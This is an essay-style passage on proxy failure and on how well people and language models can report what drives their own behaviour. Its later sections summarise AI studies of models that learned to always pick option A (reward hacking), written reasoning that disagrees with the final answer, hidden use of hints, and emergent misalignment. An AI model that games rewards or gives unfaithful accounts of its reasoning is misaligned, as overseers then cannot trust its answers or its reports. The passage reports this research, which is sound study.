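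*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that one mechanism underlies many such cases, from government targets to animal signals. The paper calls this mechanism *proxy failure* and describes it with four terms. A *regulator* is anything with an apparent goal, the *goal* is the state it tries to bring about, and a *proxy* is something it uses to approximate that goal. *Agents* are whatever the regulator rewards or selects according to the proxy.

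The opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials feared bubonic plague and paid for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. People soon noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents started breeding rats. After the program ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

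John and colleagues propose that pressure towards such failures arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. Killing rats produced tails and reduced the number of rats, while breeding them produced only tails. Once tails were worth money, people put their effort into whichever method produced them most cheaply. The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Lincoln Electric, where typists were paid by the keystroke and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

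Pressure does not always lead to failure, because competition limits how bad a company's measures can become. A company whose targets drift too far from what makes money may go bankrupt. Economists also use the risk of such drift to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of tying pay to measured performance.

The agents also don't need to intend anything, according to John and colleagues. A Virginia opossum can bear more young than she has teats, and one observer saw 18 newborns racing for 13 teats. Reaching a teat quickly is a sign of good health, but it also depends on strong forearms. An infant that has put its growth into its forearms may therefore beat a healthier rival.

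A published reply to the theory denies that this is a failure. The objection has some force, because a newborn needs strong forearms to reach a teat, and one that can't reach a teat will starve whatever its other qualities. The reply also rejects the example of runaway sexual selection, in which a showy trait spreads because mates prefer it, whether or not it indicates health. John and colleagues acknowledge that biologists have long disagreed about how reliable such signals are. Calling either example a failure also requires assigning a goal to the mother or the choosy mate, which raises the same difficulty that evolved drives did.

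Rules of thumb raise a more serious problem for the theory. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall is an imperfect proxy, but unlike the count of rat tails, it doesn't get worse the more people rely on it. One explanation is that there is no conflict of interest between memory and the rest of the mind, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted an income more than they wanted fewer rats. If they had shared the officials' aim, tails might have been a good measure. On this view, conflicting interests cause much of the failure that John and colleagues attribute to the proxy.

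Rules of thumb do fail when circumstances change. For example, heavy news coverage of plane crashes can make crashes seem more common than they are. This resembles CoinRun more than the rat bounty does, because nobody is exploiting a measure. John and colleagues allow for such cases when they note that a proxy can reflect only a limited set of environments and may not track the goal in others. But most of their examples involve agents finding ways to raise the proxy.

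### Addiction

John and colleagues also apply their theory to addiction, with the system that sets priorities among behaviors as the regulator and patterns in the brain that compete for influence as the agents. They treat dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, as one of the proxies for value that the brain uses to compare very different activities. Dopamine has more to do with wanting a thing than with enjoying it. Many addictive drugs raise the dopamine signal directly, so the brain overvalues whatever led to the drug and other activities lose their appeal.

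On this account, the feedback itself is wrong, because the drug produces a signal of value without providing anything of value. Addiction is then more like a wrongly specified reward than like goal misgeneralization.

Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, objects that the theory doesn't explain how addiction differs from ordinary choice, since both depend on the same reward process. He proposes that they differ in timing, because people prefer an addictive proxy only temporarily, while a goal is something they still want after such preferences have passed.

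One common explanation of temporary preferences is that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gradually. In a standard formula, a reward of size $A$ after a delay of $D$ days has a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Take $k = 1$, a reward of 50 in ten days and a reward of 100 in fifteen. Today they are worth about 4.5 and 6.3, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. When the tenth day comes, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger only about 16.7, so the person takes the smaller. Ainslie adds that people may also fail to anticipate how strong an appetite will be when it returns.

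This explains why someone with an addiction can sincerely resolve to stop, then give in and regret it. It also shows why addiction is a poor model for a learned proxy. A miser may always prefer money, and the CoinRun agent ran to the right in level after level. Neither has a calmer period in which the original goal takes over again. Ainslie accepts that without some change over time, one could distinguish an addictive proxy from a normal goal only by its eventual effect on evolutionary fitness.

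Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, suggest another difference. They describe addiction as a state in which a system that normally balances many goals gets stuck on one. People usually want many things, such as food, rest and company, and each goal limits how far they pursue the others. This gives a miser some protection, since he may notice that he is cold or lonely. Someone with several learned proxies that don't conflict, such as a tidy inbox and a high step count, has less protection.

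### Whether the feedback was at fault

By the first section's test, the rat bounty and the typists' pay were wrongly specified rewards, because breeding rats and tapping one key both earned money. Neither is an example of goal misgeneralization. Mill's miser is closer to the CoinRun agent, because saving really did bring him what he needed while he was learning to value it. "Misplaced priorities" covers both kinds of case, and they score very differently:

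| Feature | A means wanted for itself, such as the miser's money | Pressure on a measure, such as the rat bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback shaped the behavior | Often. Money brought food and safety when he was poor. | No. The bounty paid for tails from rats that people had bred. |
| The proxy and the intended goal agreed in training | Largely, as long as he had to save to meet his needs. | Only until people found an easier way to get tails. |
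| The skill survives the shift | Yes. He is still good at making and keeping money. | Yes. The breeders were good at producing tails. |
| The behavior is flexible pursuit | Yes. He will use any method that brings in money. | Yes in people, though hardly in newborn opossums. |
| The holder breaks no standard of their own | Usually. He may be proud of his thrift. | Doubtful. Many breeders must have known what the bounty was for. |

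The miser therefore fits the checklist better than habit or evolved drives do, and at least as well as misunderstanding does. Unlike a misunderstanding, his love of money can continue even when he knows what money is for.

### "I forgot what it was for"

People can describe this kind of mistake in themselves, without knowing any theory, by saying "I forgot what it was for." Unlike "junk food" or "people-pleaser", the sentence applies to almost any activity. Someone can say it and still believe that the means was once useful and that they meant no harm. It also fits the agent that collected more keys than it could use.

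The word "forgot" is a problem because it implies that the speaker once knew. Mill's miser wanted food and safety before he wanted money for itself, and an official can usually learn a rule's purpose before becoming attached to the rule, so somebody can remind them of the original purpose. The key-collecting agent may never have valued chests separately from keys, because more keys nearly always meant more chests in its training. If so, it has no earlier aim to recover, and telling it what keys are for would teach it that purpose for the first time.

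Reminders do not always work on people either. Allport mentions the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced his terror of locomotives to an early fright but remained terrified. This is only one man's experience, and a phobia is not a means that has become an end. But a rich miser could plausibly explain exactly what money is for and still go on hoarding it. The sentence doesn't fit him, because he hasn't forgotten anything.

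People can also learn to value a means without ever having wanted the end. Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she has really learned something, and at her school learning always earns her a good grade. She may come to want the grades and never care much about learning. If her interest disappears when the exams stop, it is because she only ever cared about the grades, as she might say herself, and not because she forgot what they were for.

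That is also an ordinary sentence, and it accurately describes a learned proxy, including the fact that she never held the intended goal. But it names one particular proxy, and she had little reason to suspect she was pursuing it while learning and good grades still coincided.

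## What people can report about the causes of their own behavior

The girl who cared only about grades might have realized this before the exams stopped if she had asked herself why she was studying. To test how well people answer such questions, psychologists have established what influenced a person's choice and then asked that person to explain it.

Philosophers use the word "introspection" more narrowly than people tend to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that cannot be used to learn about anyone else's. Most philosophers would not count thinking about why you ended a relationship last month as introspection, because the events are too far in the past, although people may call it that.

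### The stocking study

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment on the subject, a supposed consumer survey that asked passersby to judge the quality of some clothes. The researchers tried to influence people with the smell of the garments, which didn't work, but found partly by accident that position mattered. When 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

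Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

Nisbett and Wilson were unsure why position mattered. They suggested that people were following a shopper's habit of looking at everything before deciding, which would favor whatever they saw last. If so, the habit somewhat resembles a learned proxy, since people kept following it even when the goods were all the same and there was no reason to wait.

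In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mother used it.

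These studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A group result also doesn't show which members were affected. Someone choosing at random among four identical pairs would take the rightmost one a quarter of the time, so some of the shoppers who denied that position influenced them were probably correct.

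### Shared theories of what causes what

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead to such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. They base these judgments on theories that mostly come from their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have reached that answer by asking himself why people enjoy parties. He might have used his own memory of the party only for a quick check that his worst enemies weren't there.

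If this is right, outsiders should be able to explain a choice about as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested this by giving women a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. The correlations were as follows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

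| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as good (0.98), presumably because everyone knows that academic credentials count. For the other qualities, both groups made much the same mistakes. Each correlation is based on only five details, so the exact values mean little, but the two groups agreed closely every time.

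On this account, people explain their behavior correctly when the real cause was easy to notice and seems plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. University admissions officers can say fairly accurately how they weigh an application because they know the official rules and hear about it when they depart from them. The account predicts that people will explain their behavior badly when time has passed, when the cause was something that failed to happen, or when the cause was the order or position of the options, which seems too trivial to affect a judgment of quality.

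A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence of self-awareness. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting it as evidence only if it is more accurate than the explanation an observer would give from a general description of the situation. This tests for privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an observer with the same external evidence would lack.

They did think that people know what they are paying attention to and what they are sensing, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. But they thought people lack access to the processes that produce these states.

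*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the stocking study has led many researchers to distrust introspection for bad reasons. They assume that people should be able to introspect the psychological causes of a decision, when the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding. They also confuse introspection with activities such as reasoning about a choice or looking back on it.

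This is a fair criticism of the broader conclusions people draw from the study. A shopper could have known that she was comparing the stockings and starting to favor one pair without knowing why the last pair appealed to her. But the criticism doesn't help someone looking for a learned proxy, because that person wants to know the cause. If introspection was never a way to find causes, they will need another method.

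### Tired or just used to coffee

People easily overlook habit as a cause of behavior. In the earlier experiments on commuters, people seldom predicted that a traveler would miss a new shortcut out of habit. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, investigated whether people also overlook habit when they explain their own behavior.

*Wake up and smell the habit* (Miller, 2022) describes the researchers' first study, an online experiment with 809 adults. Participants first recalled a positive, negative or neutral memory, which was meant to affect their mood. They then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or right-hand key. Finally, the researchers asked whether they would help by doing extra trials, and participants answered by pressing one of the keys. Those who had practiced the "no" key extensively were more likely to refuse than those who had practiced both keys equally.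 Practice affected the answers far more than mood did, but participants were more inclined to attribute their answers to their mood.

The researchers controlled both the practice and the memories, so they did not have to guess at the causes. But some refusals may not have been decisions, because people may have pressed the familiar key by mistake and then explained an answer they hadn't meant to give.

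The second study followed the coffee drinking of 112 American college students. When asked why they drank coffee, they rated tiredness about twice as important as habit. The researchers then recorded every two hours for a week whether the students had drunk coffee and how tired they were. Habit predicted coffee drinking about as well as tiredness did.

Tiredness did matter, but the students overrated its importance. It is hard to say by how much, since a rating of importance and the strength of a statistical prediction are different kinds of measure. The question may also have been ambiguous. A student who started drinking coffee to stay awake in lectures could truthfully say that she drinks it because she gets tired, even if on most mornings she buys a cup because she is walking past the café.

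The error persisted when Mazar and Wood paid people for accuracy, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain it. It also persisted when people explained someone else's behavior. Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict this, because a shared theory that people act on how they feel would mislead them about strangers as well as themselves.

### Choosing a home to rent

The stocking and coffee studies concern influences that people would not usually offer as reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied the considerations that people deliberately weigh. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States. Some made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, each described in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real movies and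 later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to report on it.

Afterwards, the participants said how much they had cared about each attribute and which method they had used. To check these reports, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each home a value

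$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

and tends to choose the home with the higher total. Here $x_i$ is the home's position on attribute $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight that the person gives to that attribute.

The researchers also allowed for three shortcuts, which people could combine. A person might use a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they considered, or note only which home was better on each attribute, not by how much.

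A made-up example with two attributes shows how choices can reveal the method. Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. The standard method multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.395 for A and 0.405 for B, so someone who uses it slightly prefers B. Someone who considers only size will choose A. So will someone who notes only which home is better on each attribute, because A then gets the full 0.75 for size and B gets the full 0.20 for its kitchen. Across a hundred choices, such differences let the researchers estimate both the weights and the method.

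People's reports of their weights were often very accurate. The average correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at identifying their method, which 35, 36 and 47 percent got completely right in the three studies, compared with about 17 percent by chance.

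Morris and colleagues applied much the same test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed each of 421 observers all of one earlier participant's choices, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that participant's weights and method. The participants did better than the observers, although they had not been paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, and the participants were 24 to 35 percent more likely to name the right method.

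This result surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction for the weight correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher.

Being more accurate than observers doesn't prove that people introspected. A participant might have remembered turning down small apartments, or known that she was the kind of person who would hate one. Morris and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate. They suggest a stronger test, in which researchers use a subtle visual cue to change how people choose and then ask them to report the change, much as in the stocking study but with better measurements.

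Accuracy also ranged from near perfect in some people to worse than chance in others. Scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict accuracy, so people who feel that they know themselves well may be no more accurate than anyone else.

### Which kind of cause a learned proxy resembles

The accurate reports in the rental study are compatible with the mistaken ones in the stocking study. The attributes of the homes were on the screen, people had just used them to choose, and the questionnaire listed them again. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected good reports under these conditions. They would have had more trouble explaining why participants were more accurate than the observers, although they accepted that people have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to.

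People were bad at identifying what had influenced their behavior when the influence was something they would never have considered a reason, such as a garment's position on a table. In Mazar and Wood's studies, the influence came from repeating an action, either in one session at a keyboard or over a much longer period of drinking coffee. Nothing in front of people showed how often they had done it before.

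A learned proxy could resemble either case, depending on what one asks about it. If the employee whose real aim is an empty inbox made a hundred choices between imaginary working days, described by the number of emails answered, the number of mistakes and so on, he might accurately report that he cares most about the number answered. He would probably do much worse at explaining how he came to care about it. His manager's praise built that preference over many months, as repetition builds a coffee habit, and he can always give a more respectable reason, such as wanting to help customers.

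Even the first kind of report may be difficult while the proxy and the intended goal still coincide. Morris and colleagues made sure that the two homes in each pair differed on every attribute, and they varied the attributes from one choice to the next. Suppose instead that larger homes had always been sunnier to exactly the same degree, so that $x_1 = x_2 = x$. The two attributes would then contribute

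$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,x$$

to the total. A person who cared only about size would make the same choices as one who cared only about sunlight, and neither an observer nor a fitted model could tell them apart. The person might still know which attribute she had been looking at, but the rental study can't show whether she would.

Nisbett and Wilson review some older experiments in which researchers asked people about behavior they had learned from reward. Volunteers said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter responded with "good" or "uh huh" to words of a certain kind, such as plural nouns. The volunteers began to say more words of that kind. Early researchers reported that people were unaware of this influence, but later researchers questioned volunteers more thoroughly and concluded that everyone who had learned had noticed the connection.

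Nisbett and Wilson reply that the connection could hardly have been more obvious, since the experimenter's approval was almost the only thing that happened. In a 1969 study, Rosenfeld and Baer disguised the connection by letting the learners believe that they were running the experiment. Even when questioned extensively, the learners reported no awareness of what had influenced them. Praise at work or school is probably closer to the disguised version, because it is mixed in with everything else that happens there.

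Ordinary life also does little to correct a mistaken explanation. Nisbett and Wilson describe a man who blames his insomnia on stress. He can always find something stressful to point to, and if he sleeps well during the worst week of his life, he can conclude that the stress exhausted him. Likewise, the employee can point to a grateful customer whenever he wants evidence that he answers email quickly to help people.

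None of these studies examined a proxy goal revealed by a change in circumstances. To do that, researchers would have to reward people for choices in which two features always went together, ask them which feature they were pursuing, and then separate the features to see which one they chose. They would also need observers who had watched the same training, to find out whether the learners knew more than the observers did. This experiment is easier to run on language models, because researchers can control what a model learns. Some have already compared models' reports with weights fitted to the models' choices, much as Morris and colleagues did with people.

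## What language models report about tendencies they learned in training

A language model's reports about itself are easier to check than a person's, because researchers choose the examples and rewards that shape the model and can then test it on as many new cases as they like. One experiment reproduces the CoinRun setup almost exactly, with a correct answer in place of the coin.

### Always answering A

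*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* describes an experiment on ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The researchers turned arithmetic word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and rewarded the models for choosing the correct one. In the main version, the correct option was always A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. In a control version, the position of the correct option varied.

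The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions. After the control training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 67 percent right. After the main training, it chose A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, roughly what guessing would achieve. The accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82 to 31 percent. The larger Qwen models went through the same training but mostly kept solving the problems.

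The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, the small Qwen model chose A 77 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. The researchers also asked it to choose between killing people for money and honest work. When killing was option A, the model chose it in 84 percent of 50 attempts. When the options were swapped, it never chose killing, so it had learned to favor a position rather than violence. Further training with the answers in random positions lowered the 84 percent figure only to 70 percent. However, this test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

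Some of the models could still do the arithmetic, as the reasoning they wrote before answering shows. In one problem, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly reached $2, which was option D, and then chose A. A search for the correct number in the reasoning found such cases in 19 percent of this model's answers, while a second language model acting as a judge found them in 66 percent. These figures are too far apart to establish the exact rate, but both were much lower after the control training (0 and 6 percent).

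Anyone who believed that the written reasoning showed how the model chose would have predicted D. In the stocking study, shoppers similarly favored the pair on the far right but gave other reasons for their choice. In one reply to the career question, the small Qwen model chose killing. The reply described earning money by violence as not uncommon in some countries, then warned that nobody should ever consider it.

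The training probably contributed to this split. It rewarded the final letter and the layout of the reply but never the reasoning. The models first practiced answering with a letter alone, then with the letter before the reasoning, and only in the last stage with the reasoning first. By then, choosing A may have become well established. Choosing A is also a rather poor example of flexibly pursuing a goal, since it requires no adjustment to circumstances. It looks more like a habit than the CoinRun agent's behavior did.

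A model's written reasoning can also reveal more than its answer. The same paper cites work from 2026 in which Young gave models misleading hints. In 55.4 percent of cases where a model followed the hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. Whether a model appears able to identify what influenced it can therefore depend on whether one reads its reasoning or only its answer. It can also depend on whether anyone asks, and nobody asked the models that chose A what they had learned to do.

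### Describing a learned tendency

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues asked language models about tendencies they had learned in training. They first fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that showed a tendency, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure computer code, but never described it. The models could still describe the tendency afterwards. For instance, one trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

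A very small change to a model can produce this effect. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough. An adapter of this kind leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two trained vectors:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity also reproduced the full behavioral effect. The patterns differed between kinds of behavior, so the researchers did not find a general faculty of self-knowledge.

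These models had only one tendency to learn, and it was obvious in their training examples. Anyone who had read a few hundred examples of reckless decisions could have described it too. A harder test is to ask a model for exact quantities that it could not guess from common sense.

Plunkett (2025) used such a test in *Self-Interpretability*. It resembles the study of people choosing homes to rent. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated and extended it in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. In one case, the model chose between washing machines as if it were Gregor Samsa. The machines differed in five ways, including noise and price. Each character had five hidden weights, drawn at random and scaled between −100 and 100. The correct choice was the option with the higher weighted total, as in the standard model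 from the rental study. If Samsa's weight on noise was +100, the model had to learn from examples that he wanted a loud machine.

The training data contained only choices, not the weights behind them. After training, the researchers estimated the weights from new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute. The model could not see its earlier choices, so it could not infer the weights from them.

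Plunkett found that models could report their learned weights accurately, and that further training in making such reports improved their accuracy, even for decisions the models had not learned through fine-tuning. Atkinson and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on the stage of training. At an early checkpoint, the choices of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters already matched the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices poorly, at about 0.25. At a checkpoint three times as far into training, the correlation between choices and hidden weights was 0.92, and the correlation between reports and choices was 0.83, although nothing in the training had rewarded accurate reports.

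Five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to report the random weights well. The reports of two middle-sized models correlated negatively with their choices, and nobody has explained why. A model can therefore act very consistently on a learned preference while its reports about that preference are uninformative or misleading.

Before any of this training, all but the smallest model could already report their preferences somewhat better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. A model that prefers quiet washing machines, and reports that it does, may just have learned that most people dislike noise. Nisbett and Wilson give a similar explanation of how people can describe their own motives correctly without observing them. Because the weights used in training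 are random, a model can't use common sense to work out what they are.

### What changed inside the model

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for what had changed between the early checkpoint and the later one. A language model processes text through a series of layers. When the researchers switched off parts of the fine-tuning layer by layer, the later checkpoint responded to changes five or six layers closer to the input than the early checkpoint did. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough in the layers for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it.

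In a further experiment, researchers fine-tuned all 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its choices matched the preferences it was trained on, but it described those preferences poorly. Its descriptions were much better when they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. The preferences were the same in each case, so whether the model could describe them depended partly on which layers stored them.

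The researchers then tried to identify accurate reporters without reading their reports. They built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. For each model, they estimated which parts of the new weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

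This is better evidence than accuracy alone that a report comes from the same source as the choice it describes. But the two groups overlapped, so the measure cannot establish this for an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model with a low score could be a "correct confabulator", which reaches the right answer in some other way.

These models also may not have been reporting their own preferences. The researchers' prompt had the model imagine being the character and then state how it had weighed each attribute. The model may have been reporting what it had learned about Gregor Samsa, just as a personal shopper can list a client's tastes without introspecting.

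The five attributes also varied independently, as in the rental study, so the training data were enough to determine every weight. These experiments therefore did not include the situation in which a proxy forms, where two attributes always go together.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, a model may start behaving badly in ways the examples didn't contain, such as giving dangerous advice or insulting people. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) investigates whether models can report such a change in themselves.

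They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts, counting only the most harmful of ten replies to each. They also had the models rate themselves on scales such as good or evil and harmless or harmful. Averaged over the three sizes and put on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were as follows:

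| Stage | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between actual harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. The self-ratings contained real information, since the models had been given no examples of their own harmful replies to base them on.

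The self-ratings were less informative after the repair. After the trivia models trained on correct answers, their self-ratings fell most of the way back to the starting point, but their replies were still far more harmful than at the start. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models. The two columns come from different kinds of test, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would probably have judged the repair more successful than it was.

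The ratings also have an explanation that does not require self-knowledge. The trivia training taught the models to give wrong answers. If a model would have called itself "harmless" before that training, the training favors the answer "harmful", which would be true only by coincidence. This cannot explain all the ratings, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, and their training did not consist of false statements.

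Alternatively, fine-tuning may make a model write as a malicious character would. Vaugrante and colleagues mention an "evil persona" that other researchers have proposed. Such a character gives bad advice and also calls itself evil, so the self-description would be another effect of the fine-tuning, and the model need not have observed any change in itself. Such self-descriptions would still be useful to an auditor, but much less so for detecting a proxy such as "choose A" or "answer email quickly", because no familiar fictional villain has that tendency and describes himself as having it.

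### Whether an outsider could do as well

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) applied a version of this standard to language models. One model predicted some property of how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt, and a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior made the same prediction. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second did.

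The proposed mechanism is that the model internally simulates its response to the prompt, then works out the property in question, such as the second letter of that response. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks and disappeared when a longer response was required. Training in self-prediction did not improve performance on other self-knowledge tasks.

Self-simulation would reveal a proxy only if somebody first thought of the right situation. If a model could simulate itself playing CoinRun with the coin in the middle of the level, it might correctly predict that it would run past the coin to the wall. But a person who can describe that situation already suspects the proxy and could run the model instead, as the paper points out. A model answering the general question "What are you trying to reach?" has no particular situation to simulate, and in every training level the coin was at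 the wall.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, extended the comparison to ten newer models without training them in self-prediction. In one task, a model had to name a particular word among the first ten of a reply it had not yet written. The models succeeded between 38 and 60 percent of the time. Across all tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. This was an easier standard to beat than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the other models had not studied the model they were predicting.

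A smaller experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests how such self-prediction could arise. They trained a model to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words, then had it predict the first word of its reply. Its predictions improved, although it had not been trained to make them. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to associate each question with a word, and that this association produced both the reply and the prediction. If so, a report can be accurate because the tendency it describes also produces it. This works when the report and the behavior are the same word, but not when the behavior is a move in a game and the report is a sentence such as "I run to the wall."

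Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models. Researchers can calculate which of two sentences a model treats as more probable and compare this with the model's answer when asked which is grammatical. Song and Mahowald checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of another model with nearly identical knowledge, which is a harder test than a comparison with a less similar model. Similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model had in reporting on itself.

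This result concerns knowledge of grammar, not goals, and the models were fairly small. It does show that privileged access explains little when a model is compared with a nearly identical one. To show privileged access by the same standard, a model's report of "I choose A" would have to match its own behavior better than that of another model trained on the same questions.

### Classifiers that see only the input

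In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined two studies in which models seemed to read their own internal states. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues gave models short statements about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They measured the model's internal activity for each statement and used it to sort the statements into two groups. After seeing some statements with their group labels, a model could often label new ones correctly, which looked like knowledge of its own activity.

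Singh and colleagues trained basic classifiers on the same task using only the numerical code the model assigns to each word before any layer processes it. The classifiers had no information about the internal activity that defined the groups, yet they did at least as well as the models. The labels could be predicted from the statements themselves, so a model could learn them without introspection. When the researchers redefined the groups so that they no longer followed the meaning of the statements, the models' accuracy dropped close to that of always naming the more common group.

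The second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used prompts that contradicted facts the models knew, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to sort cases into three groups according to how strongly their internal activity favored the correct answer. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models got 46 and 48 percent right. A classifier given only the two names in each case, such as "France" and "Rome", without any information about the conflict, got 50 and 57 percent.

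These findings undermine the two studies that Singh and colleagues examined, but they do not necessarily apply to the others. Singh and colleagues did not run their classifiers on the work by Betley, Plunkett or Binder, and they say that Plunkett's random weights protect strongly against this kind of shortcut. They note that Plunkett's models may still have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves without monitoring the decision as they made it. Accurate stored knowledge would be enough for someone trying to uncover a learned proxy.

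### Noticing an inserted concept

Another approach is to change a model's internal activity directly and see whether it notices. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To represent a concept such as text in capital letters, he recorded the model's activity in response to a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activity in response to an ordinary prompt. This gives a vector $v$, which he added to the activity $h$ at a chosen layer:

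$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might insert a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In the example with capital letters, the model reported something unusual before it had written anything it could have inferred the concept from. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have invented many of the details they added.

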